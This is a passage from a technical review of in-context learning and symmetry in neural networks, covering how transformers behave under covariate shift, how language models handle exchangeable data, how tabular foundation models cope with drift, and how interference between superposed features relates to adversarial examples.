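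Good performance on new tasks is less assured when each label is a vector. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies labels of the form y = Bx, where B is a hidden matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. On long isotropic prompts with unit variance, the paper's layer predicts PBQx_query, where P and Q are learned matrices. If every B in training is diagonal, any invertible diagonal P gives zero training error when Q = P⁻¹, because diagonal matrices commute. But if P = diag(1, 2) and the layer is tested on a B with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), it predicts as if the rows were (1, 0.25) and (1, 1).

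Here the symmetry is in the tasks, since flipping the sign of one coordinate in both x and y leaves every diagonal rule unchanged. Training does not penalise a layer that fails on rules without that symmetry. Cole and colleagues prove that such solutions exist whenever all the training matrices are diagonal in a common basis and the test matrices are not, under mild further conditions, but they do not prove that training finds them. They also show that the problem cannot arise if only multiples of the identity commute with every product B₁⁻¹B₂ of training matrices. For covariate shifts, their error bound includes the difference between the training and test covariance matrices, and more data does not reduce that term.

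### Training on varied covariances

The single layer still failed when Zhang and colleagues varied the covariance during training. In their analysis, each prompt had its own diagonal covariance matrix, with entries drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

To see why, consider long prompts and one coordinate with variance λ. If the layer multiplies that coordinate by a, its expected squared error is λ(aλ − 1)². Averaged over prompts, this is smallest at

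a = E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3.

The layer is then correct for coordinates with variance 3, gives a third of the correct value at variance 1, and overshoots at variances above 3. Averaged over covariances, its prediction is a third of the correct value. These are still the best predictions the layer can make, and their mean squared error is a third of that from always answering 0. Training on varied covariances removed the constant that the layer relied on, and the layer cannot compute the inverse of S for each prompt.

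Rotating the covariance at random doesn't help a single layer either. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) analyses prompts whose inputs share a stretched covariance, which is randomly rotated for each prompt. Each input on its own has a rotationally invariant distribution, and so does the whole prompt if everything in it is rotated together. But S is still stretched within each prompt, in a direction that changes from prompt to prompt. For S to be proportional to the identity, a prompt must remain equally likely when we rotate each of its examples separately. To predict the mechanism, we therefore need to know what the symmetry group acts on as well as which symmetry the data has.

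The same analysis shows that the output of L layers of linear attention is a polynomial in S of degree at most L, and a polynomial can approximate an inverse. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that L layers with suitable weights can carry out L steps of gradient descent, and the result approaches the optimal predictor as L grows.

A network with a few layers can still rely on constants, though. Two gradient steps with sizes 1/4 and 4 leave an error proportional to

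(1 − λ/4)(1 − 4λ)

in a direction with variance λ. This is zero at λ = 4 and at λ = 0.25, so two steps solve the stretched example exactly, and every rotated version of it. On ordinary isotropic inputs with unit variance, however, the same two steps give 3.25 times the correct answer. The two-layer mechanism no longer depends on the direction of the stretch, but it does depend on a short list of variances.

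Larger transformers handle changes in covariance better than one linear layer does. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on 20-dimensional regression. A network trained only on inputs with identity covariance did well on prompts whose variances were drawn from an exponential distribution. On the same prompts, a single layer trained the same way would have three times the error of always answering 0. The larger network failed when all those variances were multiplied by four or nine. Networks trained on varied covariances did better on these larger variances, but still did worse than least squares when the factor was nine.

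Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) found a similar limit in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*. Their 12-layer transformers, trained on isotropic inputs with unit variance, handled inputs scaled by 0.33, 0.5 or 2 to some extent, but not by much larger factors. Their task was easier in one respect, because the hidden weights came from a short list that the network could memorise. The single layer, by contrast, had a fourfold error at a factor of 2, so these networks were probably not using a single fixed step. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, that varied training inputs made transformers more robust to covariate shift. They warn against inferring the algorithm from a near-optimal training loss, since different algorithms can have the same loss on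 the training distribution.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) suggests that extra computation can matter even when the training loss is already zero. It studies a linear transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly before producing its output. Training with more repetitions moved the solution towards a general gradient-descent solver and improved results on unfamiliar distributions, while the error on the training distribution stayed at zero. This fits the polynomial picture, in which a solution tuned to particular variances has less advantage over a general one as the number of steps grows.

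*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs weights that let a linear attention network fit a line to points with a single input variable, without assuming any particular distribution of inputs. This shows that such a network can represent a solution, but doesn't establish whether training would find it.

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) proves that linear transformers with context-augmented inputs generalise robustly under distribution shift. It controls the shift through moments of the likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability in use divided by its probability in training, and this limits the shifts that the guarantee can cover. For example, when Gaussian inputs double in size, the second moment of this ratio under the training distribution is infinite, so a bound based on it would not limit the error. The theorem is therefore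 compatible with the fourfold error of Zhang and colleagues' layer.

### Failures with another cause

Some regression failures have causes other than a broken symmetry. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025, since revised), Naim, Bolte and Asher trained 12-layer transformers to fit polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in one variable, drawing inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. At test time they kept the same input range but drew the coefficients from a range up to ten times as wide.

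For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 9 × 10⁻⁶ on the training distribution to 27.06 at ten times the range. Part of that increase reflects larger answers, but the error also rose as a fraction of the error from always answering 0, from 0.00002 to 0.65. The examples contained no noise, so least squares would have been exact throughout.

Zhang and colleagues' layer tolerates this task shift perfectly, because if every label is ten times larger, so is the layer's prediction. The inputs have not changed, so a stored covariance can't explain the failure. The test coefficients are still as likely to be positive as negative, so the shift preserves that symmetry of the training data.

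Naim and colleagues blame two parts of the transformer. One is the normalisation step just before the output, which rescales the network's internal vector to a bounded length. They prove that this bounds the prediction too, so the network must fail once the correct answers are large enough. The other is attention, which gives nearly all the weight to one example when its score far exceeds all the others, so the network effectively ignores the rest. They found that the effective number of positions the query attends to fell to about 1.8 in the first layer when queries came from nine times the training range.

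Their controls weaken both explanations of the error at ten times the range. They retrained the network without the final normalisation, and also with several other kinds of attention. They then tried a network with neither component, which encodes each example separately and averages the results. All of these networks failed in much the same way. The table gives mean squared errors for straight lines, by the width of the coefficient range relative to −1 to 1.

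| Network | Same range | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Retrained without final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.63 | 35.98 |
| Retrained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.71 |
| Averaging network, no attention | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 41.92 |
| Standard, trained on −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

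Naim and colleagues tried flattening the attention weights, both after training and throughout it, but that did not help either. They also measured concentrated attention when they changed the query but not the coefficients, which is a different shift from the one in the table.

A simpler explanation fits all six rows. Training never required the networks to scale their predictions with labels outside the training range, and nothing in the architecture of five of the six forced them to. The sixth uses a transformer to turn the inputs into features, then fits the labels by ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large weights, so multiplying all its labels by ten multiplies its prediction by exactly ten. Training on a wider range helped within that range but reduced accuracy at the original scale. When the range was −100 to 100, the errors ran into the thousands.

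The linear-attention row is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result. Their layer computes a single product that is linear in the labels, but a twelve-layer network can combine the labels nonlinearly, so linear attention alone does not guarantee that its predictions scale with them.

Other architectural changes may help. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) reports that CoQE, a network with a separate encoder for the task, did better at regression than a standard transformer of similar size. The tests included four shifts on linear functions. In one, the query came from a distribution three times as wide as that of the examples.

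The failure in one of Naim and colleagues' tests could have either cause. They trained a transformer to fit straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. It failed, even though the inputs were no larger in magnitude. They conclude that a change in the range of inputs is enough to cause the failure. But a layer with stored constants would fail too. To fit a line with an intercept, it would have to store the inverse of a matrix that contains the average input. That average changes from 0.5 to −0.5 in the test, so the stored inverse would be wrong. On long prompts, the layer would predict y = 7x − 4 when the true line is y = x.

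Different test inputs could distinguish these explanations. Suppose the input is 0.5 most of the time, and −0.5 or 1.5 with probability 1/24 each. These inputs have the same mean and variance as uniform inputs between 0 and 1, so a layer with stored constants would still answer correctly on long prompts. Large errors would have to come from something else, such as inputs outside the training range.

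## Exchangeability: when the order of examples carries no information

Zhang and colleagues' regression layer averages yᵢxᵢ over all the examples in a prompt, so reordering the examples doesn't change its prediction. Many other predictors can also replace a list of examples with a short summary, such as the number of times each outcome occurred. The summary keeps all the information needed for the prediction if the examples are exchangeable, but it can leave some out if the process that produces them changes partway through the list.

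### De Finetti's theorem

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, state de Finetti's theorem as follows. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, there is a hidden parameter θ, with some probability distribution π, such that the observations are independent draws from one distribution once θ is known. For a sequence of zeros and ones, θ is the chance of a one. The probability of any particular sequence with s ones among n observations is then

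P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ π(dθ).

The right-hand side contains s and n but not the order of the observations. A Bayesian predictor computes the probability that the next observation is a one by dividing the probability of the sequence with a one added by the probability of the sequence so far. Both probabilities depend only on s and n, so the prediction does too.

The theorem can fail for finite sequences. If someone shuffles one red card and one black card and deals both, the two orders are equally likely, but the second card always differs from the first. No mixture of independent draws can guarantee this. But the division still works, because the probability of a finite exchangeable sequence also depends only on how often each value occurs.

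Training can push a network towards this predictor. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider sequences generated by drawing a task from a prior and then drawing the sequence from that task. They score predictions by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what came next. On such sequences, the exact Bayesian predictor has the lowest expected log loss at every position. A network trained on exchangeable sequences would therefore ignore order completely if it had unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimisation, but real networks only approximate this.

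### A coin that someone may have swapped

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The integral above then equals s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, and the probability that the next toss is a one is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

After 0000011111, this gives 6/12 = 0.5, as it does for all 252 orders of five ones in ten tosses.

If someone replaced the coin after the fifth toss with another that has its own unknown bias, the first five tosses are irrelevant. The new coin has shown five ones in five tosses, so the predicted probability of a one on the next toss should be 6/7, or about 0.86. Predicting 0.5 instead adds an average of 0.41 bits of log loss on that toss.

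The order can matter even if swaps are rare. A single coin produces the sequence 0000011111 with probability 1/2772, while two coins, swapped halfway, produce it with probability 1/36, 77 times as high. If 1 per cent of all sequences have a swap halfway, the probability that this one did is 44 per cent, and the right prediction is 0.66. For 0101010101 the right prediction stays at 0.50, because a swap would not make it more likely. Pooling all ten tosses is therefore optimal for exchangeable data. If swaps are rare, it is close to optimal on most sequences but clearly wrong on the few that show signs of a swap.

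Order can also matter without any drift. Baker and colleagues trained a second network on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. The hidden task is then a table of transition probabilities, and a predictor needs to count the transitions of each kind. With a uniform prior on each transition probability, the chance that the next symbol is 1 after 0000011111 is 5/6, because all four 1s that had a successor were followed by a 1. After 0101010101 the chance is 1/6, whereas a predictor that counts only 1s would give 0.5 for both sequences.

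### Order that matters and order that does not

A network can ignore order that matters, as when it answers 0.5 after a swap. It can also react to order that doesn't matter, for example by predicting 0.6 for a shuffled list of tosses and 0.4 for the same list reversed, when the right answer is 0.5 for both. Averaging these two predictions cancels their errors.

Training on exchangeable data penalises only one of these mistakes, needless sensitivity to order, which in this example adds 0.029 bits of loss per prediction. Ignoring order is the best policy on such data.

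Language models learn mostly from text, where order usually matters. Ye and Namkoong note that nobody expects the tokens of a text to be exchangeable, though larger units such as question-and-answer pairs may be. When a prompt contains a list of coin tosses, a language model has to infer whether their order carries information.

### Testing whether language models ignore order

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*. Given the observations so far, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one. A predictor therefore can't change its average forecast by generating more data itself. After five ones in ten tosses, the uniform-prior predictor gives 0.5. If it generates an eleventh toss, its forecast becomes 7/13 after a one and 6/13 after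 a zero, and the average is still 0.5.

Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial of 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. The company running the trial uses a language model to fill in the remaining outcomes and decides from the results whether to stop early. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, but if the model violates the martingale property, its predictions can depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

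In the experiments, each language model continued a list of observations many times, and statistics of the continuations were compared with those of a Bayesian reference model. The models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. When they continued 50 coin tosses with 25 more, most models stayed within the reference model's 95 per cent intervals, but GPT-4 fell outside them for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Deviations were more frequent when the continuations were 100 tosses long. When the models continued 100 draws from a bell curve with 50 more, all except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated in a test with 80 patient records written in words, where a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30 to 70 per cent.

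The results for long continuations are the hardest to interpret because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small departures accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a departure at each step, at least one will occur in 22 per cent of 25-step continuations and 63 per cent of 100-step ones. They therefore limited the length of the continuations and removed outliers. The failures on shorter continuations are better evidence.

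A model that violates the martingale property may still be reasoning well. Suppose someone believes that the coin gets swapped from time to time. After a run of ones, they will give a high probability of a one on the next toss, but a probability close to 0.5 for a toss in the distant future. These forecasts violate the martingale property, but they are sound Bayesian reasoning about a process that drifts. The tests show that the models did not treat the data as exchangeable, but they don't show whether the models were incoherent or had allowed for change.

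### Right on average over orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, and measure how much their sensitivity to order costs. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of these predictions over orders. Then

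average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the extra log loss from using the model's prediction instead of b. J is never negative and is the part of this extra loss that averaging over orders would remove. In the example with predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, KL(b ‖ q̄) is zero, so J equals the entire extra loss of 0.029 bits.

For lists of 256 coin tosses, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion version. The researchers first mixed 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into each prediction to prevent infinite losses. For lists with four possible symbols, the extra losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits respectively. After averaging over orders, the two models' coin-toss predictions were within about 0.002 and 0.001 bits of the Bayesian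 ones, although this comparison measured the divergence in the opposite direction.

Chlon and colleagues also used a linear readout of the smaller model's internal activity to recover the number of ones and the length of the list almost perfectly (R² = 0.9998). They then copied the activity along a few learned directions from one prompt into another with a different count. This moved the second prompt's prediction 85 to 88 per cent of the way towards the first's, while copying along random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses something close to the count and length, which are a sufficient summary of the list under de Finetti's theorem. The experiment does not establish that the model uses only this summary, and the model's sensitivity to order suggests that it also uses other information.

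Much of that sensitivity comes from how the network marks positions. Chlon and colleagues changed only the position labels, so that every example was labeled as if it came first in the prompt. The variance of predictions across orders fell by a factor of about 21, while the average loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task that required position information because the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

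How much order hurts predictions varies widely between tasks and models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212, and 319 of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong were wrong in every order. On questions answered from shuffled pieces of evidence, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

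These findings are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Log loss on the next observation can be small at every step while errors accumulate over a long continuation, so a model with low log loss may still be unsuitable for filling in data for 50 patients. Log loss is also averaged, so a model with a low average could still make a severe error on a rare order such as 0000011111.

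A common remedy is to shuffle the prompt several times and average the predictions. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) do this in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* to make predictions approximately independent of the order of the context. They treat consistency under invented data as a separate condition, which shuffling does not guarantee. Averaging over shuffles also removes any evidence of drift, so a model that correctly raised its prediction after 0000011111, where the order suggests a swap, could no longer do so.

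### Networks that ignore order by design

Designers can also build a network whose output cannot depend on order, for example by leaving out the position encodings, instead of averaging afterwards. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) shows layer by layer why leaving them out works. Chlon and colleagues confirmed this in small transformers trained on coin tosses. Without position encodings, the variance across orders was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. With four standard encodings it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the networks with position encodings had learned to make almost no use of them.

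The usual restriction of attention to earlier tokens, called a *causal mask*, can make the order of examples matter even without position encodings. Chlon and colleagues conclude too generally that failures of exchangeability come from the position encoding and not from the transformer architecture. Their network without encodings also combined all the examples symmetrically, so it doesn't show what happens when only the encodings are removed.

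Invariance to the order of the context is also weaker than exchangeability. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example. A model draws its first two symbols independently, each a 1 with probability 2/3, then makes the third a 0 with probability equal to the average of the first two. Swapping the first two symbols never changes the prediction for the third, so the model ignores the order of its context. But it produces 110 with probability 4/9 and 011 with probability 1/9, while an exchangeable model would give both the same probability.

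The difference matters when a model generates several observations in a row. Mittal and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that has either two heads or two tails. The forecast probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both, but one toss of the second coin reveals the result of every later toss, while the fair coin stays unpredictable. A model can express this difference only by generating more than one toss. In their tests of sequential choice between two options, using longer continuations reduced the loss from poor choices by up to 60 per cent compared with one-step forecasts.

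They then compared two designs on sequences from random smooth functions with added noise. One let all the context examples attend to each other, which makes predictions independent of their order, and the other used an ordinary causal mask. The two did equally well on sequences no longer than those in training. On longer sequences, the causal mask did about 10 per cent better, and it needed up to 20 per cent less training. It also needed less computation to run, because it could reuse earlier results, whereas the order-invariant design had to recompute every example whenever a new one arrived.

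In preliminary experiments a year earlier, Ye and Namkoong found that masks designed for exchangeability worked better than shuffling the training data or adding a penalty for sensitivity to order. The studies compared different alternatives, so they do not contradict each other, but together they do not clearly support building in the invariance. Both used simple synthetic data without drift, where a network that can read positions gains little from them.

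### Tables that drift over time

Such order-invariant networks are widely used for tables. TabPFN is a transformer that receives labelled rows, such as past loan applications and their outcomes, and a new row whose missing label it predicts without further training. According to *TabMGP* (2025), TabPFN's developers trained it on exchangeable sequences to approximate Bayesian prediction, and its predictions do not depend on the order of the labelled rows. As Mittal and colleagues' example would suggest, this does not make TabPFN fully exchangeable. *PFN-TS* (2026) notes that neither TabPFN nor TabICL, a similar model, satisfies the martingale property exactly.

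If the relation between rows and labels changes over time, TabPFN has the same problem as the coin predictor. One remedy is to add the date as a column, which gives the network access to the order even though it ignores how the rows are arranged. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is enough. The researchers also trained a new version on synthetic tables whose causal relations shifted over time. Each model received rows from earlier periods and predicted labels in later ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, for 8 synthetic and 10 real data sets.

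| Model and the rows it received | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-trained, all periods with dates | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Standard, all periods with dates | 0.567 | 0.661 |
| Standard, all periods without dates | 0.467 | 0.668 |
| Standard, latest period only | 0.574 | 0.637 |

On the synthetic data, adding dates helped the standard model about as much as discarding all but the latest period. In one data set of moving clusters, the standard model mostly kept its old class boundary despite having the dates, while the drift-trained model moved its boundary with the clusters. The architecture can therefore use time if it is trained on data where time matters. The real data give much weaker support, since the confidence intervals of the first three rows overlap. Dropping the older examples reduced the score there, presumably because they were still informative.

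Another remedy is to choose which rows the network receives. In *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, Lourenço, Gama and Xing (2025) fed TabPFN from a sliding memory and reported that it beat ensembles of incremental decision trees on all their drifting benchmarks. In *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) designed a memory that keeps recent and uncertain examples and removes redundant ones.

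A simple window of the most recent rows may be enough. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which past rows to keep on nine data streams. Keeping the most recent rows worked as well as the more elaborate methods, except on one stream where labels arrived late. Training on drift still helped, as the drift-trained TabPFN averaged 83.8 per cent accuracy with the same kind of window, against 80.5 per cent for a standard version of the same size. More rows were not always better. On a stream with abrupt changes, TabICL scored 93.8 per cent with the latest 500 rows and 93.5 per cent with the latest 1,000. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the longer window mixed rows from before and after a change.

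A window of recent rows fails when an old pattern returns after its rows have left the window. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recall or Relearn?* on a later version, TabPFN v2, with its weights fixed. In the first five batches after a pattern returned, accuracy with the window was 17 to 51 per cent on three standard streams. With stored rows from the pattern's earlier appearance, the same network reached at least 99 per cent. Emptying the window whenever a detector signalled a change gave 81 to 88 per cent.

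Stored rows helped only if they came from one pattern. Wu and colleagues cut eight streams into blocks of 500 rows and stored them for reuse. When the blocks lined up with the changes in pattern, the stored rows improved accuracy by 3.09 percentage points over emptying the window. When each change fell 200 rows into a block, the stored rows reduced accuracy by 3.67 points. Realigning the blocks on the same data produced a gain of 3.01 points. Wu and colleagues also prove that an ideal predictor, given a mix of rows from two noiseless rules with the same distribution of inputs, follows the rule that supplied most of the rows. The coin formula also follows the majority when it predicts whichever outcome has been more common.

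Random test splits can hide these failures. *TabReD* (2024) notes that researchers often split tables at random even when the rows have dates, so the training and test rows have the same mix of periods. On eight industrial data sets, testing on later rows instead changed the ranking of methods considerably.

Choosing rows by date can't help if no labelled rows come from the population the network has to predict. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including four versions of TabPFN, on groups that differed from the labelled rows in region, poverty level or the share of each label. In the regional test, every labelled row came from outside the southern United States and every test row from inside it. They report falls of 0.003 to 0.060 in the area under the ROC curve, which measures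 how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

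## Sign symmetry: how overlapping features cancel on average

Sign invariance, which means that flipping the sign of any value leaves the probabilities unchanged, can also matter inside a network. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, each feature interferes with the readings of the others. These disturbances mostly cancel if their signs are random, but add up if their signs agree.

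### Superposition and interference

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in the vector of numbers that a layer produces. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one, the layer's vector is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

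A layer with 400 numbers can have at most 400 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically have a dot product, or *overlap*, with a size of about 1/√400 = 0.05. *Superposition* means storing more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap.

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

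aⱼ + Σ aᵢoᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other features and oᵢ is the overlap between vᵢ and vⱼ. The first term is the true value and the sum is *interference*. Absent features have strength zero and add nothing. No arrangement of the directions avoids overlap altogether. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower bound: if the directions far outnumber the m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√m.

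### Random signs and aligned signs

Suppose 100 other features are active, each with strength +1 or −1 and an overlap of 0.05 with the feature being read. If the signs are independent fair coin flips, the interference averages zero and its standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5.

If all 100 signs are positive, the interference is 100 × 0.05 = 5, ten times its typical size. With fair coin flips, this happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so it has almost no effect on the average loss. But moderate errors are common, and on about 6 per cent of inputs the interference is at least 1 in size, as large as the feature itself.

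The general formula for the mean square of the interference is

Σᵢ Σₖ oᵢoₖ E[aᵢaₖ].

For i ≠ k, flipping the sign of aᵢ alone negates the product aᵢaₖ. If the flip leaves the distribution unchanged, the average of this product equals its own negative, so it is zero. Only the terms with i = k remain, which sum to Σ oᵢ²E[aᵢ²]. The same reasoning shows that the interference has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the feature being read.

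It matters that each sign can flip separately, because if all 100 features are +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, the interference still averages zero but its size is 5 on every input. Even weak positive correlations increase the interference. If every pair of features has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.5 × √(1 + 99ρ), which is 0.7 for ρ = 0.01 and 1.65 for ρ = 0.1.

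### Independence and sparsity

Independence is not a symmetry, and it doesn't make interference average zero. If the strengths of the other 100 features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the interference averages 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A network can subtract the constant 2.5 and read the feature quite accurately. But when the other features are all absent, the subtraction makes the reading 2.5 too low.

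Sign-symmetric features can also be dependent. For example, each feature's strength could be +R or −R with an independent sign, where R is a shared size that varies from input to input. The cross terms would still average to zero. For this kind of readout, cancellation requires only that the features be uncorrelated and that the network subtract any average interference. Sign symmetry guarantees that the features are uncorrelated and that the average interference is zero, so the network doesn't need to subtract anything.

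*Sparsity* means that each feature is absent from most inputs. It reduces interference by leaving fewer terms in the sum, but it isn't a symmetry either. As Shi and colleagues note, if at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1 and overlaps no larger than μ, the interference cannot exceed kμ, whatever the signs. With four active features and overlaps of 0.05, the limit is 0.2. This guarantee holds only while inputs remain sparse.

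Cancellation alone does not make superposition worthwhile. Suppose a network stores two independent features with equal variance as opposite directions in one dimension. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each, which is no better in total than storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, linear networks never represented more features than they had dimensions, but networks with a threshold could.

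### Toy models without sign symmetry

In Elhage and colleagues' standard model, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Strengths are never negative, so flipping a sign produces an impossible input. The network compresses the list of features x into a shorter vector Wx and reconstructs the list as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a constant for each feature.

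With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When features were rarely absent, it stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon.

In the pentagon, if one feature has strength 1 and the directions have length 1, the interference with the other four is 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative b removes the positive ones. This b also reduces the active feature's value, which the network offsets by making its direction vectors longer. The threshold removes each error separately, so positive and negative errors don't need to cancel.

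This mechanism fails when too many features are active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. The network exactly recovers any feature that is active alone. But when all three are equally strong, their directions add up to zero, so the layer's vector is the same as when all three are absent, and no later computation can tell the two cases apart. If each feature is independently present on 1 per cent of inputs, all three occur together on one input in a million. This failure would be common on new data where the three features always occur together.

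Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of inputs that, when not zero, were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. These inputs are sign-symmetric, but the researchers used them to show that networks can compute with overlapping features, not to test whether their errors cancel.

### When interference helps

Real features are often correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks can then use interference as evidence. Suppose two words always appear together in the training data, and a network stores both in the same direction with a squared length of 1/2. When both words are present, each adds 1/2 to both readings, which gives the correct value of 1. If a text contains only one of the words, both readings are 1/2, so the network can't tell which word is present.

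Prieto and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, giving about 1.62 million training examples. They then trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct these lists. The networks gave similar directions to words that occur in similar contexts, especially when the layer was narrow or training penalised large weights. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" pointing the same way as "December". A linear readout recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), although none of their directions were perpendicular.

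The network's reconstruction of a word can depend heavily on context. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 on held-out text, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the held-out examples that contained "Beatles". By a criterion of 0.5, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words in an 800-dimensional network, and another 4,073 words needed the nonlinear threshold.

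In a footnote, Prieto and colleagues note that if correlations in test data differ from those in training, interference will no longer match the signal exactly. Presenting "Beatles" alone is an extreme case because it removes all context. This failure is closer to shortcut learning than to reliance on a symmetry, because the network fails when correlations disappear, whereas a readout that relies on random signs fails when they appear.

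In Elhage and colleagues' smaller experiments, networks represented correlated features in perpendicular directions when they had enough dimensions and in similar directions when they didn't. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

### The link to adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although the correct answer is still the same. In one explanation based on superposition, the attacker makes small changes to many features and chooses each sign so that the interference adds up. In the example with 100 overlaps of 0.05, suppose the attacker can change the feature strengths by a vector of length ε. Changing each of the 100 overlapping features by ε/10 with the right sign shifts the reading by 0.5ε without changing the feature being read. Random signs would typically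 shift it by only 0.05ε.

The experiments on toy networks used sparse, non-negative features, so they test whether unusual combinations of features cause errors, not what happens when the data loses a sign symmetry.

Elhage and colleagues limited the attack to 10 per cent of the average input's length. Vulnerability, measured by the damage to the reconstruction, more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features, 20 dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity. Vulnerability to the same kind of attack correlated almost perfectly with the number of features per dimension (r ≈ 0.99). Vulnerability to a different attack dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so their arrangement matters as well as their number.

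Changing sparsity also changes the data, which could confound the comparison. But Gorton and Lewis found that at a given sparsity, *adversarial training*, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. They could therefore check that an attack had changed the network's answer but not the correct one. For a linear network, the most efficient attack from class s to class t is proportional to

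Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where E is the matrix that compresses the input and wₜ and wₛ are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes. Attacks found by a standard search matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so the match mainly confirms that the search works.

The controls are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily reduced accuracy under attack.

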